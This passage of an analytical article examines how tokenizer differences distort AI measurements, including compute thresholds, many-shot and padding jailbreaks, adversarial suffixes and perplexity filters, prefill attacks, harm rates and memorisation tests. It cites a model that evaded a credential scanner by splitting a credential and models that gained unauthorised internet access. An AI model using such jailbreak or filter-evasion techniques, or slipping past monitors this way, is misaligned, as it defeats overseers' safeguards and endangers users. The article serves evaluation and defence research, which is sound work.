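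A tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way, and developers train models on text split that way. But a model generates one token at a time and sometimes builds a word from smaller pieces than the tokenizer would use. Chatzi and colleagues found differences of up to 15% in German. They saw the problem in GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models, and more often in less widely used languages. For Turkish and Swahili, one GPT-5 model gave identical answers with different token counts on at least 7% of prompts.

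The differences don't necessarily average out over a long answer. In German translations by a GPT-4o model, once a word had appeared in a non-standard split, every later occurrence used the same split in 88% of cases. A researcher who runs the standard tokenizer over saved answers may therefore get a lower count than the billed one. Chatzi and colleagues propose restricting models to standard splits during generation. In their tests, this made little difference to quality or speed.

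### Training on equal numbers of tokens

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. *CWM* explains that passing a token forward through the model takes two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The two passes together give the factor of 6 in the formula for training compute, *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out attention.

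Suppose two developers each train a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of English. Both use about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. One uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, and the other uses the version of that tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled, which averages 3.71. The first model trains on 45.7 trillion bytes of text and the second on 37.1 trillion, or 19% less. To cover the same amount of text, the second would need 12.3 trillion tokens and about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

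The same problem affects rules about how many training tokens a model needs per parameter. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a ratio of 60 bytes per parameter for English, which matches the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter only if a token averages 3 bytes. Part of the disagreement may come from how each study counts parameters, since the 60-byte figure excludes parameters tied to the vocabulary.

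Bytes are a better unit than tokens for this rule, but the best number of bytes per parameter varies with the language. When Limisiewicz and colleagues trained models on one language each, the best ratio was about 58 for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian and Hindi. They also inserted a meaningless byte after each byte of English text, which doubled its length without adding information. The best ratio rose to 91, which suggests that the amount of information in each byte matters. When they trained models on six languages together, the best ratio was roughly 70 for all six.

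These corrections are small compared with how far developers depart from the rule. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute-optimal amount of training data for Llama 2 7B at about 150 billion tokens. The model was trained on 2 trillion, about thirteen times as many, and no plausible tokenizer ratio is large enough to account for that difference.

### Should larger models have larger vocabularies?

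Tao and colleagues concluded that they should. They wrote the cost of training as

*C* ≈ 6 (*N*_nv + *Vd*) · *H* · *f*(*V*)

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, *d* the model's width, *N*_nv the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, *H* the number of characters in the training text and *f*(*V*) the number of tokens per character. A larger vocabulary lowers *f*(*V*), so the text takes fewer tokens. But it also adds parameters to the layer that scores every possible next token.

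"Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" estimates, from experiments on models with up to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters, that the best number of vocabulary parameters grows roughly as the 0.83 power of the number of non-vocabulary parameters. By this rule, Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. In a test with models of about 3 billion parameters, raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens at equal training compute increased the average score on seven benchmarks from 50.3% to 51.6%.

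Limisiewicz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their main experiments, the best average token length fell from 3.69 bytes at 10^20 FLOP to 3.33 at 2 × 10^21. They also trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. At 10^20 FLOP, models with the full Llama 3 vocabulary predicted test text best. At 2 × 10^21, models with 90% of that vocabulary disabled did slightly better, using 0.8466 bits per byte of text compared with 0.8479 for the full vocabulary.

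They give three reasons for the disagreement:

- **The cost of the vocabulary.** In a small model, the output layer takes up much of the computation, so a small vocabulary saves a lot. In their own models with the Llama 3 tokenizer, computation outside the main body of the model fell from 73% of the total in the smallest to 7% in the largest. A trend towards larger vocabularies among small models may therefore reflect this shrinking cost and not continue at larger scales.
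- **The range of token lengths.** They estimate that changing the size of a byte-pair vocabulary gives only about 3 to 4.5 bytes per token. Tao and colleagues may have seen improvement up to the best length but not the decline beyond it.
- **The test passages.** Tao and colleagues tested models on passages with equal numbers of tokens. Longer tokens make for longer passages, and text late in a passage is easier to predict because more context precedes it. This favours large vocabularies.

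Schaeffer and Koyejo call the conflict unexplained. These reasons are plausible, but measuring how much each contributes would require experiments that vary only one of them at a time.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also found an error in the code behind the advice to use larger vocabularies. The code uses a thousandth of the true vocabulary size when it converts characters to tokens. Correcting this lowers the best vocabulary size for one of the test models from 35,000 to about 20,000, which is below the 32,000 that Tao and colleagues used as their baseline. Tao and colleagues also trained only one model per vocabulary size in that test, so the gain of 0.6 percentage points could be due to chance.

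The advice to use shorter tokens can't be extended to the largest models either. The formula that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to ordinary tokenizers gives a best length of 0.7 bytes per token when extrapolated to 10^26 FLOP, which is impossible because a token can't be shorter than one byte. The formula from their main experiments gives 2.2 bytes per token. Both extrapolations go far beyond their data, since their largest training runs used 50,000 times less computation than 10^26 FLOP.

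Longer tokens, however, make a model cheaper to run. The reduced Llama 3 vocabulary improved prediction by about 0.15% but needs 23% more tokens for the same text. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend longer tokens for developers who want to lower running costs. Since developers weigh these costs differently, the research gives little reason to expect their tokenizers to converge.

### Legal thresholds in operations

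Some AI laws apply above a certain amount of training computation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 of 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Setting the threshold in operations avoids a problem with setting it in tokens. If a law set its threshold at 10 trillion training tokens, a developer with 12 trillion could switch from the reduced Llama 3 vocabulary to the full one and report 9.7 trillion without removing any text.

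The tokenizer can still determine whether a model crosses a threshold set in FLOP. Suppose that two developers each train a 200-billion-parameter model on the same 36.6 trillion bytes of English. The first developer's tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token, so training takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the European threshold. The second's averages 3.71, so training takes 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses it. The difference in legal treatment reflects a real difference in training computation, but the extra computation may have made the second model only slightly more capable.

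Outside estimates of training compute also depend on the tokenizer. If a developer publishes its token count, 6*ND is correct with that count, and converting it to another tokenizer would introduce an error. If the developer gives only the size of the text, an outsider has to guess the number of bytes per token. Guessing 4.57 when the true figure is 3.71 makes the estimate 19% too low. An error of that size matters only for models close to a compute threshold. Mistakes about model size can be far larger. For example, using DeepSeek V3's total parameters instead of its active ones would overstate its training compute 19-fold.

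These thresholds also exclude the computation used to run a model after training, so a larger token budget can make an agent more capable without bringing it closer to a threshold.

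## Which findings about jailbreak length and answer length depend on the tokenizer?

Jailbreak researchers count tokens in the prompt, in the strings some attacks add to it, and in the model's answer. A different tokenizer would change many of the thresholds they report, such as the prompt length at which a model stops refusing, but it would rarely reverse a trend. None of the studies below varied only the tokenizer, so the conversions here are calculated, not measured.

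### Long prompts full of examples

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how models respond to a long prompt containing many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate had still not levelled off. The results fitted a power law:

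−log *P* = *C n*^−α + *K*

Here *P* is the probability of a particular harmful answer, *n* is the number of examples, and *C*, α and *K* are constants. The left side is an average over many questions and falls as harmful answers become more likely.

This curve needs no conversion because *n* counts examples. If an example averages *m* tokens, plotting the curve against tokens changes the coefficient to *C m*^α but does not change the exponent. The tokenizer ratio *r* should be nearly constant along the curve because short and long prompts draw their examples from the same collection.

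Comparing two models at equal token length is less reliable. Suppose an example averages 270 tokens with one tokenizer and 365 with another, so *r* is 1.35. A prompt of 69,000 tokens then holds 256 examples for the first model and 189 for the second. If α is 0.25 and *K* is zero, −log *P* is about 8% higher for the second model. If it is 10 for the first model, it is 10.8 for the second, which makes the harmful answer less than half as likely, even though the two models respond identically to the same examples.

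This error is easy to mistake for better safety training. Anil and colleagues found that both standard kinds of safety training, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, raised the coefficient but left the exponent almost unchanged. The attack therefore needed a longer prompt to work, but training did not stop it. If the graph's horizontal axis shows tokens, a tokenizer that uses more tokens for the same text also raises the coefficient. Plotting the number of examples instead of tokens avoids this confusion.

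Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B but a different effect of training. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a proper refusal. On a test whose examples show an assistant insulting the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so more examples no longer helped the attack. The tokenizer can't explain the disagreement, since both groups compared models before and after training. A more likely reason is that Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most 10 examples, while Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 65.

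Anil and colleagues measured −log *P* for the whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery measured its average per token, which depends on the tokenizer. On one set of questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks begin when this average falls to about 1.0. If a second model gave an answer at that threshold the same total probability but split it into 1.35 times as many tokens, its average would be 0.74. The threshold of 1.0 would therefore not carry over to the second model, although the exponent would.

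### Is it the examples or the length?

Examples vary in length. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that 256 of their examples take about 32,000 tokens. If the longest prompts in the 2024 work also had 256 examples, those examples were more than twice as long as Ackerman and Panickssery's. That difference is larger than most tokenizer ratios, so a study that reports only the number of examples omits important information about prompt length.

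Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the effect of prompt length from the effect of the number of examples. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with either a few long examples or many short ones, and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful questions. The attack success rate followed total length more closely than the number of examples. On Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text could also weaken refusals.

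If length itself causes the failure, perhaps because a model handles distant positions badly, the relevant unit is the model's own token. Kim and colleagues counted everything with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, even for Qwen. Every model therefore gets the same text at each point on the graph, which is good for comparing models on a given prompt but may misstate Qwen's thresholds. They saw a sharp rise in success near 131,000 tokens. If Qwen's tokenizer produced 10% more tokens for the same text, the rise would come at about 144,000 Qwen tokens.

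Other differences in the same experiments are too large for tokenization to explain. Most models first weakened at 512 to 1,024 tokens when the prompt held questions and answers, and at 4,096 to 16,384 tokens when it held continuous prose. These ranges are at least a factor of four apart, much more than the difference in compression between two kinds of English text.

The cause is still in dispute. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) attributes it more to the examples. It describes how the model's internal state drifts away from the region associated with refusal, by an amount that depends on the number of harmful examples. Its proposed defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt.

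### Padding and dilution in newer models

Longer contexts can raise or lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the abstract, or to about 40% according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. Changing the tokenizer couldn't reverse any of these trends.

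The lengths are harder to interpret. The random padding consisted of tokens sampled from a tokenizer's vocabulary. If every model received the same padding, a model with a different vocabulary might split those fragments into far more pieces than it would ordinary prose, and an *r* measured on prose would not apply. Hadeliya and colleagues also report a result for DeepSeek-V3.1 with 200,000 tokens of padding but list its context limit as 128,000. If both figures are in DeepSeek's own tokens, the padding can't all have reached the model.

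*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 leading models on harmful requests split into fragments and scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of text. Any ranking of the models at a given token length may depend on their tokenizers, unless every model received identical text.

The harmful share of a text is easier to compare between models than its length, because the share is the same under any tokenizer if *r* is the same for the harmful passage and the rest of the text. *LongGuard* (2026) tested models that screen text for harmful content. When harmless filler lengthened the text from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the proportion of unsafe texts they caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the harmful passage was repeated instead, they caught 42 percentage points more at 32,000 tokens than they did with filler. Dilution therefore reduced detection more than length did.

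### Attack strings of a fixed length

Some automated attacks search for a short string that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. Researchers usually fix the string's length in tokens. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) used 20 tokens for one such method, GCG, and 25 for another, PRS.

Equal lengths in tokens don't give the search equal room. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V^l* possible sequences of length *l*. Expressed in bits, that is

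*l* · log₂ *V*

and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The table applies the formula to three of the vocabularies in the study.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bits in 20 tokens | Bits in 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 14.97 | 299 | 374 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 16.97 | 339 | 424 |
| Gemma | 256,128 | 17.97 | 359 | 449 |

Gemma's vocabulary allows about 10^18 times as many 20-token sequences as Llama 2's, a difference of 60 bits. Llama 2 would need 24 tokens to allow as many. The number of possible sequences is an upper limit on the number of different texts, because several token sequences can spell the same text.

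Boreiko and colleagues found no obvious advantage for attacks on models with large vocabularies. A larger vocabulary gives an attack more strings to search, but not necessarily a larger proportion that work. The 20-token method succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama 2 7B but only 14% of those to Gemma 7B, which has a larger vocabulary. It succeeded on 28% for Llama 2 13B and 70% for Vicuna 13B, which have the same size and tokenizer. Vicuna has much weaker safety training, which evidently matters more here than the vocabulary. The vocabulary may still have some effect that this comparison can't show.

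### A common measure of how natural an attack looks

Some attacks produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch, while others produce fluent sentences. Developers often measure this difference with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. But perplexity depends on both the model and how it splits text into tokens, so values from different models can't be compared.

Boreiko and colleagues replace the model with a table of how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. They slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt and reject the prompt if the perplexity in any window reaches 38,276. This limit lets through 99.9% of windows of natural text. The limit is loose, since a uniform guess among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of 32,000.

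The filter reduced the average success rate of PRS, the strongest attack, from 89% to zero. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to the filter, the rate recovered to 82%. The adapted GCG reached 24%, and three methods designed to produce more fluent text reached 10% to 19%. PRS's lead is far too large for a change of tokenizer to remove, but such a change might alter the order of the weaker methods.

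The measure depends on the tokenizer but not on the model under attack. It splits all text with the Llama 2 tokenizer, so the same test applies to every attack. With another vocabulary, the table and the limit of 38,276 would both change, and some prompts near the limit would get a different result.

The choice of tokenizer probably also affects how the filter treats other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests and recorded how many the filter rejected. It rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but 1% in Russian and none in Chinese or Korean. They group the languages by how complex their word forms are, with average rejection rates of 42% for the complex group and 16% for the simple one. The results fit a grouping by alphabet better, since the rates were at least 17% for all eight translations into Latin-alphabet languages and at most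 1% for the four into other scripts. One possible reason is that Llama 2's vocabulary has few tokens for those scripts. The tokenizer would then split the text into single characters or bytes, which are easier to predict from one another than whole word parts.

Boreiko and colleagues also measured the computation an attacker needs, in FLOP. On Llama 2 7B, attacks reached the same success rate, 62%, against their filter and against one based on the model's own perplexity. The median attack took 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP against their filter and 2.3 × 10^17 against the other. A test with a fixed computing budget could therefore make the second filter look safer when it only slows the attacker down.

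These FLOP figures need no correction for the tokenizer, but an equal FLOP budget allows fewer attempts on a larger model. The measure also counts zero FLOPs for an attack that someone copies from the internet.

### The cap on answer length

An evaluator has to decide how much of an answer to generate before judging it. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that this choice could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Earlier researchers had not used a standard length, so their results weren't comparable. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens in *HarmBench*, a set of 510 harmful requests and a standard procedure for testing attacks.

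The 30% figure comes from substring matching, a crude method that searches an answer for set phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The result can change with the amount of text searched. HarmBench replaced this method with a trained classifier that is less sensitive to length. The classifier agreed with human judgements 93% of the time, compared with 70% for substring matching.

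A cap of 512 tokens still allows different amounts of text depending on the tokenizer. At the compression ratios Chiu measured on English Wikipedia, it allows about 2,200 characters for Llama 2 and 2,660 for Gemma 2. At Anthropic's estimate for its newer tokenizer, it allows about 1,280. If the 30% change under substring matching is in percentage points and was spread evenly over five doublings of answer length, each doubling would change the success rate by 6 points, and an *r* of 1.35 would change it by 2.6.

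With the classifier, the error should be smaller for most answers. Mazeika and colleagues chose 512 tokens so that the success rate would have stopped changing by then, and where it has, a somewhat shorter text gives the same result. The main exception is an answer that becomes harmful late. HarmBench doesn't count vague or very short instances of harm, so cutting such an answer off early can turn a success into a failure. A reasoning model may also use up all 512 tokens before its answer begins.

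HarmBench also found that success rates are similar for models of different sizes within a family but vary widely between families. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the variation between families to training data and methods. Tokenizer differences don't affect the finding about size as long as each family shares one tokenizer. They could contribute to the variation between families, but the contrast between Vicuna and Llama 2 supports the explanation based on training.

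### How deep is "a few tokens"?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with versions of the same models without safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

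Two further experiments support this. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When Qi and colleagues made it begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. They also supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

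The basic finding appears in two models whose vocabularies differ eightfold in size, so it doesn't depend on one tokenizer, but the exact depth does depend on the tokenizer. At the average rates for English, five tokens are about 21 characters for Llama 2 and 26 for Gemma. The phrase "I apologize, but I cannot" has 25 characters. At Anthropic's estimate for its newer tokenizer, five tokens would be 12 or 13 characters, enough for "I apologize,". Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer therefore gives some models more of the answer than others, so it would be fairer to compare models after supplying the same words to each.

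Later work has tried to extend the effect to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a new training method with a standard one on three models and measured how strongly each suppressed harmful text at positions up to 128. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the new one. This 2.7-fold gain should hold with a different tokenizer, because it compares the methods over the same stretch of text, but the token positions of that stretch would change. At Llama 2's average for English, tokens 20 to 100 run from about character 86 to character 430.

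*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state indicates much more clearly whether an answer is harmful when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through. This signal grew stronger further into the answer. Inserting an ordinary token, such as a line break, worked far less well. The result depends on particular tokens in the model's chat format and not on a length, so it doesn't need converting between tokenizers. Testing it on another model family requires that family's equivalent marker.

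How well safety training works in other languages depends on whether it covers a fixed number of tokens or a complete refusal phrase. Suppose a refusal takes five tokens in English and ten in a language with a token premium of 2. Training that covers five tokens reaches only halfway through the refusal in that language, so protection may be weaker. If training covers all ten tokens of the phrase instead, the model may be just as safe as in English.

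Qi and colleagues studied refusals in English, so their results can't separate these possibilities. Repeating the experiment with translated answers would help, but languages also differ in how much safety training they receive. A cleaner test would keep the language fixed and vary only the tokenizer, though the way a tokenizer splits words may weaken refusals by itself.

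## What happens to harm rates and detection thresholds defined per token?

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by some measure of how much the model did. If that measure is tokens, a tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens lowers the rate. Perplexity filters, memorisation tests and some multiple-choice scores also divide by a token count or fix a length in tokens, so their results depend on the tokenizer.

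### Harm per million tokens

Suppose two models write the same 4 million characters, including ten harmful passages. The first model's tokenizer averages four characters per token, so the text is 1 million tokens long and the rate is 10 harmful passages per million tokens. The second model's tokenizer averages three, so the same text is 1.33 million tokens long and the rate is 7.5, which makes the second model look 25% safer.

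Counting reasoning tokens in the denominator would cut the per-token harm rate almost tenfold for a response like Anthropic's example, which was mostly reasoning. Padding every answer with harmless text would also lower the rate without preventing any harm.

Developers rarely publish harm rates per token of output. One of the few published uses of the unit is in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which proposes a report card that gives the frequency of harmful content per million tokens in each part of a training mixture. Even with a single tokenizer, these rates are comparable only if the parts average the same number of characters per token. Based on Roberts and colleagues' figures, technical papers would show a rate 20% lower than that of essays with the same amount of harmful content per character.

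*ActBench* (2026) reports both attack success and token use for agents, so its results can be compared per run and per token. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used an average of 149,000 tokens per run, and in 30.0% with Hunyuan 3.0, which used 207,100. DeepSeek's rate is 3.1 times Hunyuan's per run and 4.4 times per token. A model with Hunyuan's attack success rate and GLM-5.2's average of 97,900 tokens per run would appear about twice as dangerous as Hunyuan per token, even though attacks would succeed in the same share of runs.

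### Rates per response, conversation and task

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety results in several other units. It gives the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy in simulated conversations about mental health, and the share of responses with at least one factual error. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses the share of harmful queries that the model answers.

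A rate per response doesn't account for how long the response is or how much harm it contains. A response with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten invented facts, and a long answer has more chances to go wrong. OpenAI corrects for a similar length effect on HealthBench Professional, where longer answers tend to score higher, by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Because the penalty is based on characters, a new tokenizer wouldn't change it.

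Rates per message also depend on how an agent divides its work. Suppose two agents each cause harm once in 30 of 1,000 tasks, but one sends 20 messages per task and the other sends 60. Their rates are 0.15% and 0.05% of messages, so the second looks three times safer. Some harm also isn't visible in any single step. OpenAI describes a model that was blocked when a scanner detected a login credential and then split the credential into two fragments. OpenAI concludes that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for long-running models.

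Counting by conversation catches harm that builds up over several messages, but it doesn't account for conversation length. If each message has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, 1.0% of ten-message conversations contain harm and 9.5% of hundred-message ones do. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* reports a rate of this kind from 1.5 million Claude conversations. Such a rate could rise because of worse behaviour or just because conversations got longer.

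A rate per task works best when every model gets the same tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn from each conversation, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra write a new one. Its monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). The denominator is the number of tasks, so the tokenizer doesn't affect it. However, the rate doesn't account for how much each model did in its turn, and a model that attempts less has fewer chances to do damage. *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, addresses this by reporting harmful runs as a share of "effective" runs and separately reporting how many runs fail for lack of ability.

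These rates also depend on how often the model had an opportunity to do harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cases of unauthorised access to the open internet. That is about one in 120 million, but the models got access because of a misconfiguration, and the rate among transcripts with the same misconfiguration could be far higher.

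Rare harms matter at scale even when a test finds none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output on each query. With a million queries a day, it produces one a day on average. A test that samples each query once would probably miss the harmful behavior.

### Filters for improbable prompts

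Some filters catch gibberish attacks by setting a limit on perplexity. Each bit in a text's cost halves the probability that the model gives it. Written in bits, the usual formula, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, is

perplexity = 2^(total bits / number of tokens)

A prompt with a total negative log-probability of 1,200 bits has a perplexity of 16 if it is split into 300 tokens and 8 if it is split into 400. A filter that rejects prompts with a perplexity above 10 could therefore block a prompt on one model and admit it on another, even if both models assign it the same probability.

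If a text's total log-probability stays the same and the second tokenizer produces *r* times as many tokens as the first, a perplexity of *P* under the first becomes *P*^(1/*r*) under the second. At *r* = 1.35, a threshold of 1,000 should become 167. A developer who copies the old threshold to a model whose tokenizer produces more tokens gets a much weaker filter.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested an early filter of this kind. It set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught all the gibberish attacks in the main test but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. A second version scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens. Ten tokens cover about 43 characters of English on average with Llama 2's tokenizer and, by Anthropic's estimate, about 25 characters with Anthropic's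 newer tokenizer. Using the same window size with a different tokenizer therefore also changes the filter.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) ran the same 5,000 harmless prompts through four models and set each model's filter threshold so that 10% of the prompts exceeded it. The thresholds were 245 for Mistral 7B, 304 for Llama 3 70B, 378 for Llama 3 8B and 536 for Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen filter would reject more than 10% of harmless prompts if it used Mistral's threshold, and the Mistral filter would admit attacks that it should catch if it used Qwen's.

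The two Llama models share a tokenizer, so the gap between them must come from the models themselves. An *r* of only 1.14 would explain the much larger gap between Qwen and Mistral, but these models also differ in training, and the thresholds alone can't separate the effect of training from that of the tokenizer.

The formula doesn't convert thresholds reliably, because *r* for gibberish may differ from *r* for prose and the two models may assign the text different probabilities. Resetting the threshold on harmless text is safer. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google chose a false-positive rate and found the threshold that produced it on a set of harmless emails. Google warned that one threshold might not suit prompts on every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds that harmless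 technical or multilingual prompts can also have high perplexity, so a threshold set on emails may not suit other uses.

Defenders can also score every prompt with one fixed model, so the threshold stays valid when the protected model changes. The filter that Boreiko and colleagues built on the Llama 2 tokenizer has much the same advantage.

*Broken-Token* (2025) uses the tokenizer to detect encrypted or encoded text. Such text rarely matches the long tokens in a vocabulary, so the filter flags text with unusually few characters per token. Its threshold is specific to one tokenizer. A minimum of three characters per token would pass average text on the older Claude tokenizer (3.4 by Anthropic's estimate) and flag it on the newer one (2.5).

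### Fifty tokens of memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce private or copyrighted text from their training data. In the standard test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculated the probability of that continuation and counted the text as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. To reach 0.1% over 50 tokens, a model must give each token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87%.

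The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token continuation about 0.0027%. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) keeps the 0.1% threshold but uses 32 tokens, which lowers the required average probability to about 81% per token.

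Changing the tokenizer has a similar effect, because 50 tokens cover less text when the tokens are shorter. The threshold of 0.1% allows about 10 bits in total, however long the text is. The table uses Chiu's averages for English Wikipedia and Anthropic's general estimates.

| Tokenizer | Characters in 50 tokens | Bits allowed per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 260 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 | 215 | 4.6 |
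| Claude, old | 170 | 5.9 |
| Claude, new | 125 | 8.0 |

The test would be about twice as lenient per character with the newest Claude tokenizer as with Gemma 2's. Memorised passages may also have a different *r* from ordinary prose. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) mentions sequences that take 64 tokens with the OLMo 2 tokenizer and 46 with the Llama 2 tokenizer, a ratio of 1.39.

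The opening passage has the opposite effect. With shorter tokens, an opening of a given token count contains less text, which makes recall harder. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings, a gain of about 17 percentage points each time the opening doubled in length. At that rate, the 21% difference between the Gemma 2 and Llama 2 tokenizers would change the result by about 5 points. The two effects partly cancel, but probably not exactly.

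Cooper and colleagues removed some of the dependence on tokenizers by reporting results in characters. They started a new test every ten characters and measured the share of a book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted passage. This lets readers compare models at the same place in the book, although each passage is still 50 of the model's own tokens. Many of the differences are too large for tokenizers to explain. The share for *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for an early DeepSeek model of similar size.

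A continuation can also be easy to guess without any memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 similar passages written after the training data ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the later ones. At four characters per token, these continuations are about 40 and 200 characters long, and 50 tokens from the newest Claude tokenizer cover a length between the two.

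Their remedy is to set the threshold from text that the model can't have memorised, using the same model, tokenizer and passage length. Any advantage from shorter passages then raises the comparison text's scores too, which raises the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, comparing books in its training data with later books by the same authors gave thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below 0.1%. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. These thresholds and percentages should not be applied to other models.

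Other researchers have changed the unit or the length. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) measures long, nearly exact blocks in words. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the longest block was 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 821 from GPT-4.1. The report on the open model *Apertus* (2025) measures partial overlap over 500 tokens instead of requiring an exact match over 50, so small differences in length matter less. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still uses short lengths set in tokens. It compares openings of 32, 64 and 128 tokens and finds that longer ones make the result less sensitive to the text before them. The length at which that sensitivity fades will therefore also depend on the tokenizer.

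### Multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood

In many multiple-choice tests, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable as its choice, instead of having the model write an answer. Every extra token lowers an option's total probability, so this method favours short options. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual corrections, which divide the logarithm of the probability by the option's length in tokens or in bytes. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, also lists dividing by the number of characters.

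The correction can change the answer. Suppose a safety test asks what an agent should do with a customer's password that it finds in a log. The options are "Report it" and "Exfiltrate it" (secretly copy it out), and the option with the lowest score counts as the model's answer. Two models give the options the same probabilities, equivalent to 8 bits for "Report it" and 11 bits for "Exfiltrate it". Tokenizer A has a single token for "Exfiltrate", while tokenizer B splits it into three.

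| Score | "Report it" | "Exfiltrate it" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 8 | 11 | Report it |
| Bits per token, tokenizer A | 8/2 = 4 | 11/2 = 5.5 | Report it |
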